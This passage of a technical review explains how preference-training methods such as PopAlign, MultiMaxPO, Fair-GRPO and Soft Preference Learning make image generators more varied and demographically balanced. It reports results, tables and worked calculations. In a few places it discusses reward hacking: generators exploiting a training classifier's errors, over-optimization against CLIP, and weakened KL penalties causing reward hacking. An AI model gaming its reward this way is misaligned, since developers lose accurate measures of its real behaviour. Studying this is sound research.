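Raters would have seen little difference between sets drawn from SDXL. Because 6% of its doctors were women, only about one in 7,000 sets of ten doctors would contain five women and five men. Li and colleagues therefore constructed the winning sets. ChatGPT wrote 300 prompts that mention no gender or race, such as one for a botanist cataloguing plants in a forest. For the losing sets, the researchers generated 100 images from each prompt. For the winning sets, they added words for two genders and six racial groups, such as "female" or "Asian male", and generated 10 images from each version of the prompt.

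The researchers then used a face detector and a classifier to check that the people in the pictures matched the added words, and dropped the pairs that failed. During training, they captioned both kinds of image with the neutral prompt. The generator thus learned to produce for "an engineer" what it could already produce for "a female engineer". This approach needs no new photographs, but it can't add a kind of person that the generator draws badly even when the prompt specifies it.

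Li and colleagues say in their introduction that this data came from both human labellers and automatic pipelines, but the procedure they describe is automatic, and they leave a dataset judged by human annotators to future work because of the cost. Human judgement entered mainly through the researchers' choice of groups and a survey after training. PopAlign is therefore better described as preference training on synthetic preferences than as learning from human feedback, though the mathematics would be the same with human raters. The experiment tests whether a generator can learn from labels on sets, but not whether people can supply reliable labels. Albuquerque and colleagues' judges did no better than chance at comparing sets when the question named no attribute.

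In an appendix, Li and colleagues sketch how people could build the winning sets for traits that the classifier can't handle, such as non-binary gender or whether a couple is of the same sex. A judge starts with a set of generated images. At each step, the system replaces a random image with a new one, and the judge accepts the change if it brings the set closer to a fair balance. In a mostly male set, the judge would accept a woman in place of a man and reject the reverse.

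If the new images came from the neutral prompt, 94% of them would show men, so a judge would need to see about 1,000 proposed changes on average to get from SDXL's 94 men and 6 women to 50 of each. Drawing the images from prompts that name an identity would be much faster, but someone would have to list the identities in advance.

### Results on SDXL

Li and colleagues trained SDXL on four graphics processors for 750 iterations of eight images each. They then generated 100 images for each of 100 new neutral prompts and measured the discrepancy from equal shares. In the table, lower is better for discrepancy, and higher is better for HPS v2, a preference score, and CLIP, which measures the match to the prompt.

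| Model | Gender discrepancy | Race discrepancy | HPS v2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SDXL | 0.417 | 0.666 | 25.2 | 28.2 |
| Fine-tuned on the winning sets | 0.307 | 0.471 | 21.6 | 21.3 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.294 | 0.642 | 34.6 | 31.5 |
| PopAlign | 0.184 | 0.258 | 25.9 | 28.2 |
| DPO, then PopAlign | 0.189 | 0.331 | 33.2 | 31.4 |

A gender discrepancy of 0.184 corresponds to a 63/37 split, compared with about 80/20 before training. For race, the original score corresponds to one group making up 77% of the people, with the other five sharing the rest equally. After PopAlign, that group's share would be 40%. The improvement is large, but the images are still some way from equal shares. Li and colleagues don't say whether they averaged the scores of individual prompts or pooled all 10,000 images. If they pooled them, opposite skews in different occupations could have cancelled out.

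Two methods that add variety during generation, without training, improved the race score less, with the better one reaching 0.552. Ordinary DPO hardly changed the race score but greatly raised the images' preference score. Applying PopAlign afterwards lost only a little of that gain.

The DPO result doesn't show that set labels work better than pair labels, because Li and colleagues used the released Diffusion-DPO model, which was trained on different data for a different purpose. A direct test would take PopAlign's own images, pair winners with losers at random and train on those pairs with ordinary DPO. The calculation above suggests that the result would be similar, in which case most of the benefit comes from how the researchers built the sets.

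The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is fairer, since both methods used the same winning images. Fine-tuning reduced the skew but made the images match the prompt less well. Li and colleagues illustrated a possible reason with a mixture of three bell curves. Two represented a common and a rare gender, and the third represented unrelated content, such as trees, that the training data left out. Fine-tuning and PopAlign both balanced the genders, but fine-tuning lost the third curve because it only raises the probability of its training examples. PopAlign kept the third curve because it also uses the losing images, and so depends on the difference between the sets.

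Li and colleagues normally gave winning and losing images equal weight in the average μ. When they moved μ towards the losing images, which strengthened the push away from them, training broke down and the CLIP score fell to 16.3. Moving μ towards the winning images reduced the discrepancies further, to 0.170 and 0.222, but lowered the CLIP score to 26.4.

The penalty weight β involves a similar trade-off. Li and colleagues tried values of 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000, and used 5,000 for the main results. Higher values preserved more image quality but left more of the skew, so a developer who cares more about balance could lower β.

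Because classifiers make mistakes, Li and colleagues also asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to compare sets of five images from SDXL and PopAlign. Three workers judged each pair of sets. They generally found PopAlign's sets fairer and about equal in quality. The instructions told workers to consider colour and subject matter as well as race and gender, and the answer options combined "diverse and fair". Workers could therefore have chosen PopAlign for its general variety or for a better balance of people.

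Training for balance also risked making the generator ignore explicit requests. When the prompt named a gender or race, the classifiers found everything it named in 98.0% of PopAlign's images, compared with 99.8% for the original SDXL and 95.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. PopAlign's error rate was therefore 20 in 1,000, up from 2 in 1,000 for the original SDXL. On prompts that real users had written for Pick-a-Pic, many of them not about people, PickScore stayed at 21.9 and the CLIP score fell slightly, from 32.8 to 32.3.

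### Learning what looks different

PopAlign needs someone to name the groups. In *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to learn the relevant differences from people instead. Raters see a reference image and two others, and pick the one more similar to the reference. Nobody has to say whether the similarity lies in the colour, the setting or the person.

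A network first describes each image with 512 numbers, and a learned projection reduces these to two, so that every image becomes a point on a map. If a rater says that image 1 resembles image 2 more than image 3, the loss is

max(0, m + distance(1, 2) − distance(1, 3))

where m is a safety margin. With a margin of 0.1, the loss is zero if image 2 lies 0.3 away and image 3 lies 0.5 away. If the distances are the other way round, the loss is 0.3, and training moves image 2 closer and image 3 further away.

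The MAP-Elites algorithm then searches for good images in every part of the map. It divides the map into a grid, here 20 by 20, and keeps at most one image in each cell. At each step, it slightly changes the starting noise of images it has already found, generates new images and locates their cells. It keeps a new image if the cell is empty or if the new image matches the prompt better than the one already there. Ding and colleagues updated the projection four times during the search because it initially depends on early images, which are often poor.

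The generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, never changes. The search produces a varied collection of up to 400 images for one prompt and has to start again for the next. In the image experiments, the similarity judgements also came from a model, DreamSim, which other researchers had trained on people's judgements of about 20,000 groups of three images. Ding and colleagues used 10,000 of DreamSim's predicted judgements.

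For comparison, they generated 2,000 random images for each prompt and kept the 400 that matched it best. Over 100 simple prompts, such as "an image of a bear in a national park", the average distance between images was 0.517 for the search and 0.405 for the random images, and both sets matched the prompts similarly well. They used DreamSim both to guide the search and to measure these distances, so the result is partly circular. Keeping only the best matches may also have made the random images less varied than those a user would normally see.

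Independent evidence comes from a blind survey in which fifty people per prompt compared two grids of 16 images, one from the search and one random. They found the search's images more diverse in 66.7% of cases and the random ones in 24.8%. They preferred the search's images in 58.4% of cases and the random ones in 31.9%. But for the prompt about an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, more than half preferred the random ones, even though most saw more diversity in the search's images. Some said they wanted pictures more focused on the content. People can therefore judge one set more varied and the other better, so developers need to decide which judgement to train on.

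Ding and colleagues tested the effect of wrong feedback using a simulated robot arm, for which they knew the true measure of diversity. With 1,000 correct answers, the search scored 72.5 out of 100 for the quality and spread of its solutions. Reversing 5% of the answers lowered the score only to 72.4, and reversing 20% lowered it to 62.6. A version that learned its measure only once, from random solutions, scored 54.5 even with correct answers, so the timing of the questions mattered more here than a moderate number of wrong answers.

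A map with two dimensions can leave out an important difference between images of people, such as gender. If the landscape and the size of the subject explain most of the similarity judgements, the search could fill every cell with men. The search also has no target shares, because each cell holds one image regardless of how common that kind of image should be.

### Differences between people

*Generalized People Diversity* (Srinivasan, Schumann and colleagues, 2024) considers only diversity among the people pictured. Its method, PATHS, ranks existing photographs for image search and doesn't train a generator, but the ranking problem is similar. A general measure of visual difference might favour new backgrounds, and a measure limited to gender and skin tone would miss the diversity that a bride in a wheelchair adds.

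They began with an image-text model that describes each picture with 1,408 numbers. To find the part that concerns people, they gave the model phrases that combine nouns such as "bride" or "doctor" with adjectives such as "Buddhist", and looked for the directions in which the descriptions varied most. They kept 12 dimensions and removed variation that came from the background. Annotators then looked at 30,000 groups of three photographs and picked the person most different from the other two. Four people judged each group, giving about 120,000 judgements in total. Training then adjusted the 12 dimensions to match these judgements.

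The system chooses nine photographs for a search page one at a time, weighing each photograph's relevance to the query against its distance from those already chosen. Annotators compared the result with an ordinary ranking by relevance. The table gives the percentage of queries for which they found the system's selection more diverse, minus the percentage for which they found it less diverse. One test used search results for 96 occupations, in which the people are often small or shown in drawings. The other used 100 queries with clear photographs of many kinds of people.

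| Basis for measuring difference | Occupations | Diverse people |
|---|---|---|
| All visual features | −31 | +56 |
| Perceived gender and skin tone | +31 | +42 |
| Text phrases only | +28 | +52 |
| Human judgements only | +8 | +12 |
| PATHS (phrases and judgements) | +58 | +54 |

When annotators saw the selections from PATHS beside those from the text phrases alone, PATHS led by only 0.8 points on occupations and 1.3 points on the other queries. Most of the useful information may therefore have come from the phrases, although the judgements seem to add a great deal in the occupations test. The adjusted measure reproduced all the relations implied by annotators' answers for only about a third of the groups held back for testing.

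Annotators gave some traits more weight than others. In 100 groups where one person differed in perceived gender and another in skin tone, they chose the person of a different gender 81 times and the person with a different skin tone 11 times. In a smaller set of 12 groups, they consistently picked the one woman wearing a hijab. A measure trained on such answers will favour differences that people notice, so a developer who considers skin tone equally important would have to correct for that. Only eight annotators, from Brazil, Ghana, India and the Philippines, supplied the judgements, and the same pool evaluated the results.

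### The cost of each kind of question

Srinivasan and colleagues tested three ways to ask annotators about differences between people before collecting their data. Annotators could rate how different two people were on a three-point scale, say which of two people differed more from a third, or pick the odd one out of three. Accuracy on 18 questions with clear answers was similar for all three methods. The rating scale produced the least agreement, since one annotator used "somewhat different" for both a change of uniform and a change of gender. Agreement was 84% and 91% in two groups of annotators for picking the odd one out, and 83% and 85% for choosing between two people. The annotators who reached 91% had already practised on the other questions.

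| Question | Images in view | What one answer provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which picture is better? | 2 | an order of quality | variety |
| Which is more like the reference? | 3 | one comparison of distances | quality and shares |
| Which is the odd one out? | 3 | up to two comparisons of distances | quality and shares |
| Which set is more varied? | 10, in sets of five | an order of two sets | which image made the difference |
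| Does this replacement improve the set? | the whole set and one more | the value of one image in that set | how far the set is from the target |

Comparing sets instead of single images makes a rater's answer more likely to carry information about a rare group, but raters have to look at more images. If 6% of the doctors pictured are women, two sets of five contain different numbers of women 41% of the time, compared with 11% for two single images. Informative comparisons are therefore almost four times as common but need five times as many images. Larger sets would differ more often, but Albuquerque and colleagues found that they are harder to judge.

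Developers can reuse similarity judgements. Once a model has learned distances between images, it can estimate the variety of any set without more human judgements. But maximizing the average distance also implies a target. If distance depended only on perceived gender, the average would be highest at an even split, so it couldn't express a target of 30% women. To aim for particular shares, a developer still needs either labels for the images or people to compare each set with a stated target.

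### What later methods kept

Some later training methods still use groups of outputs but calculate each group's variety automatically instead of having people judge it. For text, *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) combines a reward for winning comparisons with a reward for differing in meaning from the rest of the group, as measured by a language encoder. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) lists methods against mode collapse in image generators, including a penalty on similar faces and a correction for biases in the reward model.

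The same survey describes Direct Group Preference Optimization, which generates several images for a prompt, forms preference pairs among them and trains on the pairs with a loss like DPO's. Despite the word "group" in its name, it compares individual images, whereas PopAlign compares whole sets.

People still compare sets in evaluations. *Scaling Group Inference for Diverse and High-Quality Generation* (2025) reports a study in which users judged groups of images from three generators and favoured the groups made with the paper's method for both diversity and quality. In *It's Never Too Late* (2026), participants saw two grids of four images and chose the one with "higher variety", and each pair of grids received ten judgements. Both methods select or adjust images while an already trained generator is producing them, so the users' answers measured the outcome but did not train the model.

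## Rewarding each image for what it adds to its set

PopAlign gives every image the label of its set. In a winning set of nine men and one woman, the image of the woman adds the most variety but gets the same label as the other nine. Its contribution shows up only when training averages over many sets. The problem is worse with GRPO, where every advantage would be zero if all the images in a group shared one score for the group's variety.

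Language models can get around this by writing several answers in a single text. *Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) gives the whole text one reward and compares several such texts for the same prompt. Each answer is generated with the earlier ones in context, so the model can learn to make it different. Image generators usually produce each image independently, so they can't adjust it based on the earlier ones. MultiMaxPO (Onoda and colleagues, July 2026) instead calculates how much each image adds to its set.

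### The best image for each mode

Suppose a developer wants sets that contain both red and green pictures. A fixed scoring rule rates every image from 0 to 1 on each of these modes. The score of the whole set is its best red score plus its best green score:

G = Σ w_d × max r_d(x_i)

Here r_d(x_i) is image i's score for mode d, the maximum is over the images in the set, and w_d is the mode's weight, which was 1 for every mode in Onoda and colleagues' image experiments. An image's credit is how much G would fall if that image were removed from the set.

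| Image | Red | Green | Red plus green | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The set scores 0.8 for red and 0.6 for green, or 1.4 in total. Without A, the best red score would be B's 0.7, so A earns 0.1. Without B, neither score would change, so B earns 0. Without C, the best green score would be B's 0.2, so C earns 0.4. Rewarding each image for the sum of its own scores would rank C last, although it is the only green picture. If each image's scores always added up to 1, as they do when a classifier divides its confidence among racial groups, these sums would all be equal and the generator would learn nothing from them.

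Rewarding a set for its highest score doesn't by itself produce variety. Researchers had already trained language models to make the best of K attempts score highly, an objective called max@K. But GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that with a single reward, a model can still reach the optimum by giving the same best answer every time. Variety raises the score only when there are several rewards and no single output can satisfy them all.

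### From credit to an update

In training, the generator draws more images than the set size k. For perceived race, Onoda and colleagues used 16 images per prompt and k = 5. The algorithm compares each image with every group of four others and averages how far its score on each mode exceeds the group's best, counting zero when it doesn't.

This average is never negative, so using it alone would either make an image more likely or leave it unchanged, which makes the updates noisy. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by subtracting a baseline. An image's baseline is the average improvement of the other images, calculated as if that image had never been in the group. Leaving the image out keeps the subtraction from biasing the update, and the resulting advantages add up to zero in every group. When Takashiro and colleagues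 trained the language model Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics, their method's updates had, on average, 77% less variance than those of an existing method without the baseline.

MultiMaxPO calculates these advantages separately for each mode, divides them by their standard deviation within the group and adds them up. For sets of two drawn from A, B and C, the red advantages are 0.10, −0.05 and −0.05, and the green ones are −0.20, −0.20 and 0.40. After the division, the totals are 0.71 for A and C and −1.41 for B. Training therefore makes B less probable, even though it is nearly as red as A.

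The division gives red and green equal influence, although C leads on green by much more than A leads on red. This helps a mode that has only weak examples so far. It could also amplify errors, because small differences in the green score get full weight even if no image in the group is green. The rest of the training follows Flow-GRPO, including the KL penalty.

### Why equal shares come out best

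Suppose that every image belongs to exactly one mode and scores 1 for that mode and 0 for the others. G is then the number of modes in the set. Its expected value adds up the coverage of every mode, which depends on the mode's share q_d:

Σ [1 − (1 − q_d)^k]

With k = 1, this is the sum of the shares, which is always 1. One image shows one mode, whichever modes the generator favours, so the objective doesn't reward changing the mix. With k = 2, the sum becomes 2 − Σ q_d², which is largest when the shares are equal. SDXL's images of doctors, at 94% men and 6% women, would average 1.11 genders per pair, compared with 1.5 for an even split.

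For larger k, a small increase in q_d raises the expected number by k(1 − q_d)^(k−1) per unit of probability. This gain is larger for rarer modes, so moving a little probability from a more common mode to a rarer one raises the total. The total is therefore highest when all modes have equal shares.

MultiMaxPO avoids the overshoot that can occur when raters always favour pictures of women. It draws new images at every update and calculates their credit from the current mix, so the push towards pictures of women weakens as the split becomes more even and reverses once they make up more than half.

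The proof assumes exact labels and no KL penalty, but the penalty made little difference in Onoda and colleagues' test on perceived race. In single runs, removing it raised the Fairness Score (0 if all images fall into one category, 1 if all categories have equal shares) from 0.773 to 0.792 without lowering PickScore.

Unequal targets are harder to set. Modes can have different weights, but a mode's resulting share doesn't always equal its weight. According to a formula that GX-Chen and colleagues derive, weights of 0.3 for women and 0.7 for men give 30% women when k is 2, but about 45% when k is 5. To get 30% women with k = 5, the weight for women would have to be only about 3% of the weight for men. Onoda and colleagues tried unequal weights only in a synthetic experiment. A mode with eight times the weight of the others received more than an equal share, but the effect shrank as k grew,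 as the formula predicts.

### Counting categories instead

A simpler approach is to count how many images fall into each category and reward those in the rare ones. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, use this idea in a method called Fair-GRPO. The generator draws 20 images for a prompt, and a classifier labels each by perceived gender, race and age. If n of the N images share a category, each of them earns

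log((N − n) / n)

If the 20 images show 18 men and 2 women, each picture of a woman gets a reward of 2.20 and each picture of a man gets −2.20. With ten of each, the reward is zero. For attributes with more than two categories, Fair-GRPO subtracts the average over the categories so that an even mix again gets zero. It limits each reward to between −5 and 5 and adds the rewards for the three attributes.

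Counting makes unequal targets easy to specify. For a group with target share p, Chen and colleagues give the reward as log(N × p / n), where N is the number of images in the set and n is the number showing that group. A target of 30% women in a set of 20 means 6 images. If only 2 show women, each of those gets a reward of log 3, or 1.10, and each of the 18 images of men gets −0.25. However, they trained only for equal shares.

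Counting also ignores how certain each label is, so every image in a category earns the same reward. If a category has no images in the group, no image can be rewarded for belonging to it. Fair-GRPO counts each attribute separately, so it could reach an even split by gender and by race while some combinations of the two remain rare. Chen and colleagues suggest counting combinations in future work.

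They measured the results with an index from 0 to 1. It combines the variety of people drawn for neutral prompts with a near-worst-case measure of variety across nine prompts that contain a loaded word, such as "aggressive" or "successful". Training raised the index from 0.521 to 0.677 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and from 0.655 to 0.788 for the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. Automatic scores for image quality and match to the prompt changed little.

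Results got worse for some prompts, which the index does not show. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, perceived race became more even for all nine words, but gender became less even for three of them and age for five. For "successful", the gender split went from about 92/8 to 94/6. Gender balance improved most for "aggressive", where the split went from more than 99/1 to about 91/9.

The same classifier supplied the training reward and the labels for the index, so both would rise if the generator learned to exploit the classifier's errors. Chen and colleagues nevertheless treat the rise in both as evidence against reward hacking. Onoda and colleagues' tests are stronger on this point because they relied on two evaluators that were not used in training.

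### Nine synthetic modes and seven colours

Onoda and colleagues first tested MultiMaxPO without images, on a simple policy that chose among nine modes. The rarest mode's share rose from 1% to 11%, which is an equal share. The shares did not change with k = 1 and became almost equal from k = 4 upwards. A reward for one particular mode concentrated the policy on that mode. The test mostly confirms the mathematics, since the labels were exact and every mode was present at the start.

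They then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on seven colour categories: red, green, blue, warm, cool, light neutral and dark neutral. A fixed formula divided each pixel among the categories, so an image's seven scores always added up to 1 and no image could score high on all of them. During training, the researchers multiplied each score by PickScore to discourage garish pictures.

To test the model, the researchers generated 12 images for each new prompt, took the best score for every colour and averaged these scores. The average was 0.236 for the original model and 0.370 after training. Ordinary GRPO, which scored each image by itself, reached 0.227. No learned model classified the images by colour, so the improvement can't come from a classifier's mistakes.

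### Perceived race

For the main test, Onoda and colleagues trained the same generator on 1,080 prompts for the face of "a person" in various styles and settings, using CLIP to score each image for the five racial groups. They then generated 16 images for each of 200 occupations. For the comparison with count credit, they used Fair-GRPO's reward formula but the same prompts, number of images and CLIP scores as for MultiMaxPO. This compares two ways of assigning credit and doesn't reproduce Chen and colleagues' full method.

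| Method | Fairness Score, CLIP | Fairness Score, yes/no model | Fairness Score, FairFace | PickScore | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.423 | 0.286 | 0.494 | 0.784 | 0.222 |
| GRPO on single images | 0.450 | 0.285 | 0.521 | 0.769 | 0.218 |
| Count credit | 0.479 | 0.385 | 0.561 | 0.784 | 0.222 |
| MultiMaxPO | 0.659 | 0.644 | 0.771 | 0.793 | 0.225 |

The scores for the trained models are averages over three runs. MultiMaxPO improved the Fairness Score far more than count credit did, including under the two evaluators not used in training. The three evaluators often disagree about individual faces, so Onoda and colleagues also recalculated the score using only images on which all three agreed. MultiMaxPO still raised it from 0.284 to 0.695, while count credit raised it to 0.404.

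The best method that works during generation, without training, reached 0.738 with FairFace's labels, close to MultiMaxPO. But its images' match to the prompt fell from 0.222 to 0.156. Onoda and colleagues chose its settings to maximize the Fairness Score, so milder settings might have preserved more quality but produced somewhat less balance.

The improvement was uneven across groups. In one run, FairFace labelled 27% of the people as White, down from 57% before training. The share of Black people rose from 3% to 8%, still less than half of the 20% target. The share of Latino people was already above the target at 24% and rose to 31%.

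Onoda and colleagues suggest that count credit did worse because it reduces each image to a single label and can't reward a category that no image belongs to. This explanation is incomplete, because they tried two versions that use CLIP's full probabilities and neither did better than ordinary counting. MultiMaxPO differs from these versions in taking the best image for each mode and in rescaling every mode separately. The comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

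On FLUX.1-dev, MultiMaxPO raised the FairFace score from 0.387 to 0.581, compared with 0.474 for count credit, while PickScore stayed at 0.805. The gain was smaller than on Stable Diffusion, possibly because training used only an eighth as many images per update. The results also varied more between runs.

### Pooled gains and single prompts

These Fairness Scores pool the images from all 200 occupations. The gains for individual prompts were smaller. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, all five racial groups appeared in 19% of the 16-image batches, up from 9%. If each image were equally likely to show any of the five groups, independently of the others, 86% of batches would include all five. The average number of groups in a batch rose from 3.3 to 3.7.

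MultiMaxPO's large lead over count credit also mostly disappears at this level. Count credit produced all five groups in 17% of batches and averaged 3.6 groups per batch. The rarest group appeared in about 47% of batches with each method, up from 33% with the original model.

If every occupation had MultiMaxPO's pooled shares, about 65% of batches would contain all five groups. Only 19% do, because the occupations still have different skews, which partly cancel out in the pool. A user who asks for pictures of one occupation would see less improvement than the pooled score suggests. Onoda and colleagues print the counts for three batches from the race-trained model, for a structural engineer, an ecologist and an underwriter. All three contain all five groups, so they are better than a typical batch.

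The results for the ten combinations of race and gender are similar. MultiMaxPO raised the pooled FairFace score from 0.530 to 0.746, and count credit raised it to 0.592, but the average batch contained between four and five combinations before and after training with either method. The rarest combination appeared in 24% of batches after training with MultiMaxPO, 17% after training with count credit, and 14% with the original model.

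MultiMaxPO's lead over count credit also depends on how the prompts are worded. When Onoda and colleagues rephrased the occupation prompts, for example as "a portrait of a [occupation]", the lead in the FairFace score shrank from 0.21 to between 0.06 and 0.08. These figures come from single runs.

### Training prompts with the opposite skew

A correction learned on one kind of prompt can fail on another, as happened with gender balance on FLUX.1-dev. The original model drew 91% women for a sample of the neutral prompts used in training, but 65% men for the occupations used in the test. Training for balance therefore taught the model to draw more men. On the neutral prompts, the share of 16-image batches with both genders rose from 48% to 62%. On the occupations, the share of men stayed at 65% with MultiMaxPO and rose to 71% with count credit.

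Onoda and colleagues then trained on 200 other occupations, and the FairFace score for gender rose from 0.705 to 0.795. Count credit scored lower, at 0.762, but produced both genders in more batches (61% compared with 56%). Developers should therefore train on prompts that resemble their users' prompts, and check before training whether the two sets are skewed in the same way.

Training can also disturb an existing balance. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had a nearly even gender split across all occupations combined. Training it for gender balance on the neutral prompts lowered the FairFace score from 0.823 to 0.808 with MultiMaxPO and to 0.600 with count credit.

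### What the method needs

MultiMaxPO needs named modes, a score for each mode, and more than k images per prompt. Onoda and colleagues set k to the number of modes so that one set could contain them all. Under this rule, seven racial groups, two genders and three age groups would make 42 combinations, so training would need at least 43 images per prompt. A smaller k has the same theoretical optimum, but rare modes then receive credit less often.

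The method also can't create a mode that the generator never draws, and even a mode with a 1% share is missing from 85% of sets of 16 images. PopAlign has an advantage here because its training images come from prompts that name the group. A developer could use PopAlign first to introduce a missing mode and then MultiMaxPO to adjust the shares, but neither paper tests this combination.

There were also signs of reward over-optimization. As k increased from 5 to 13, the Fairness Score based on CLIP, which also supplied the training reward, rose from 0.664 to 0.703. The FairFace score fell slightly, from 0.773 to 0.759, and the yes/no model's score fell from 0.642 to 0.629. Larger sets therefore improved the balance only according to the classifier used for training, so a developer who chose k by that score would have picked the wrong value.

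Training the generator to vary race did not make it add people to images that didn't call for them. On the 80 prompts that mention no people, 1.6% of its images showed a person, compared with 2.2% before training. But neither Onoda and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report how their trained generators respond to prompts that name a race or gender, which Li and colleagues tested for PopAlign. Developers should run that test before release, since a generator that has learned to vary race might do so even when the user asks for a particular group.

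### Where human feedback could come in

Human feedback plays only a small part in these results. PickScore, which was trained on people's choices, helped keep the colour images attractive. The scores for race came from CLIP, which was trained on captioned images. No people judged the finished sets, and Onoda and colleagues leave human evaluation to future work. Raters could compare MultiMaxPO batches with count-credit batches for the same prompt, which would show whether people notice the difference between 3.7 and 3.6 racial groups per batch.

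The scores for the modes could also come from human raters, who would label a sample of the generator's images. The developer would then train a scoring model on their labels. This would be most useful for categories on which existing classifiers disagree, such as Indian and Latino. It would also help with modes such as "playful" or "formal" book covers, for which there may be no ready-made classifier.

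A larger change would be to use people's preferences as the modes. Suppose one group of raters likes bold posters and another likes plain ones. A bold poster scores 1 with the first group and 0 with the second, a plain poster scores the reverse, and a compromise scores 0.6 with both. Training on the average score favours the compromise, which averages 0.6 while the others average 0.5. If the reward instead counts only each group's highest score for a poster in the set, a set with one bold and one plain poster earns the full score of 1 from both groups.

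GX-Chen and colleagues tested this principle on language models with ROSA, a method that takes the best output's score under each reward and averages those scores. In a small experiment, one reward favoured numbers with the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, and the other favoured the opposite parity. The two rewards cancelled out when averaged, so the model learned nothing from ordinary training. With ROSA, it learned to produce both kinds of answer about equally often.

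They also trained a language model on mathematics problems with eight automated judges, only some of which had the correct answer. ROSA was more robust to the wrong judges than ordinary training was. The test measured whether at least one of several answers was correct, which suits a model that spreads its answers across the judges' opinions. Spreading outputs this way would also be useful when a user picks one image from a set, but less so when the user sees only one image, which might suit someone else's taste.

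Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues likewise suggest separate rewards for different kinds of users, but their experiments used rewards for parts of a task, such as collecting gold or avoiding lava in a maze. For images, each group of raters would need its own reward model and enough comparisons to train it. The method would also preserve careless or prejudiced preferences if they had their own reward model, so the developer would have to decide which differences between raters deserve a separate model.

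## Keeping variety when no categories are named

MultiMaxPO and Fair-GRPO can only balance categories that a developer has listed. Someone who wants a dozen different covers for a novel has no such list, and would usually be satisfied if preference training improved the pictures without making them more alike. Researchers have tried this by changing the training objective, the reward, or the way a trained model generates pictures.

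### How much variety image models lose

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, measured the loss of variety in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after GRPO training on PickScore. The average DreamSim distance between images, computed by a network trained on human judgements of similarity, fell from 0.647 to 0.376. The Vendi Score, the effective number of different images, fell from 73 to 36. Training with a KL penalty left the distance at 0.401, so the penalty prevented less than a tenth of the loss. The images illustrating the penalty in the Flow-GRPO paper looked much more varied, but the penalty's effect depends on its weight β.

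Released models differ just as widely. Tan and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 85 prompts and computed Vendi Scores with DINO, a general image encoder. SDXL, which had no preference training, scored 8.50. Qwen-Image, whose developers used both DPO and reinforcement learning, scored 2.77, although it did best of the eight released models on four of the six automatic quality measures. The two models also differ in age, size and training data, so preference training may account for only part of the gap. (Vendi Scores from different studies aren't comparable, because they depend on the encoder and the number of images.)

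### Separate weights for variety and familiarity

The KL penalty is the cross-entropy minus the entropy. The cross-entropy is high when the generator produces outputs to which the reference model assigns low probability, and the entropy is high when the generator spreads its probability over many outputs. Ordinary training multiplies both terms by β.

Soft Preference Learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives the entropy its own weight α. Training then maximizes

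average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

and the best generator is proportional to

π_ref(x)^(β/α) × exp(r(x)/α)

If a share p of raters prefers output a to output b, the odds of a against b become

(reference odds)^(β/α) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/α)

Suppose again that 80% of raters prefer a, odds of 4 to 1, and that the reference model produces a and b equally often, so its odds are 1 and don't affect the result. With α = β = 0.1, which is ordinary RLHF, the generator's odds of producing a over b are 4^10, or about a million to 1. With α = 0.5 they are 4², or 16 to 1, so a makes up 94% of the output. With α = 1 they are 4 to 1, which matches the raters' 80/20 split.

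Raising a language model's temperature increases variety by flattening the probabilities of each next word. At high temperatures, every long answer contains a few odd words, and the text soon becomes incoherent. Soft Preference Learning instead flattens the probabilities of whole answers while keeping their ranking, so a nonsensical answer remains less probable than a good one.

Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with β = 0.1 and various values of α, then generated 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They paired each of three quality measures with each of three variety measures. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine pairs, and on six of them it also beat every sampling method they tried. In stories about a doctor, the characters became more varied, and far fewer non-words appeared than at a temperature of 1.4.

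Quality still fell as α rose. The best results came from values between β and 1, perhaps because a model that reproduces the raters' split also reproduces their mistakes. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics problems, but Soft Preference Learning beat it by 10% on hard school problems with 128 attempts each. Extra variety thus helped when the model had many attempts at a problem it usually got wrong.

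### The same probability for every good output

Soft Preference Learning still produces the better-liked output more often. GX-Chen and colleagues designed MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation) to give every output that is good enough the same probability. Choosing the right β can balance two outputs, but MARA balances any number of them by adjusting their rewards instead. It picks a good output that the reference model often produces, called the anchor, and sets the reward of every other good output x to

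r(anchor) + β × log(π_ref(anchor) / π_ref(x))

Suppose the reference model gives one good answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.02. At β = 0.1, the rarer answer receives an extra reward of 0.1 × log(30), or about 0.34. Under the training objective, this bonus multiplies its probability relative to the other answer by 30, so both end up equally common. Where there are no good outputs, the target stays close to the reference model.

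GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA increased diversity without reducing quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. Applying it to pictures would be harder, because the formula needs the reference probability of the finished output, which diffusion models can't feasibly compute. The bonus is also largest for the outputs least likely under the reference model. If a reward model scored an unlikely, faulty output as highly as the good ones, MARA would make it as common as they are. This is less of a danger where a program can check the answer.

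Many developers of reasoning models have tried the simpler change of weakening the KL penalty or replacing it with another divergence. According to *SAGE* (2026), this can raise the chance that at least one of several attempts is right, but it often destabilizes training, which leads to reward hacking or less accurate single answers.

### Why an entropy bonus fails for flow models

Rewarding a flow model for the entropy of its steps would not extend Soft Preference Learning to images, because the weight α would multiply a constant. Tan and colleagues found that this entropy stays the same during training, since the noise schedule fixes the width of each step's distribution and the network only moves its centre.

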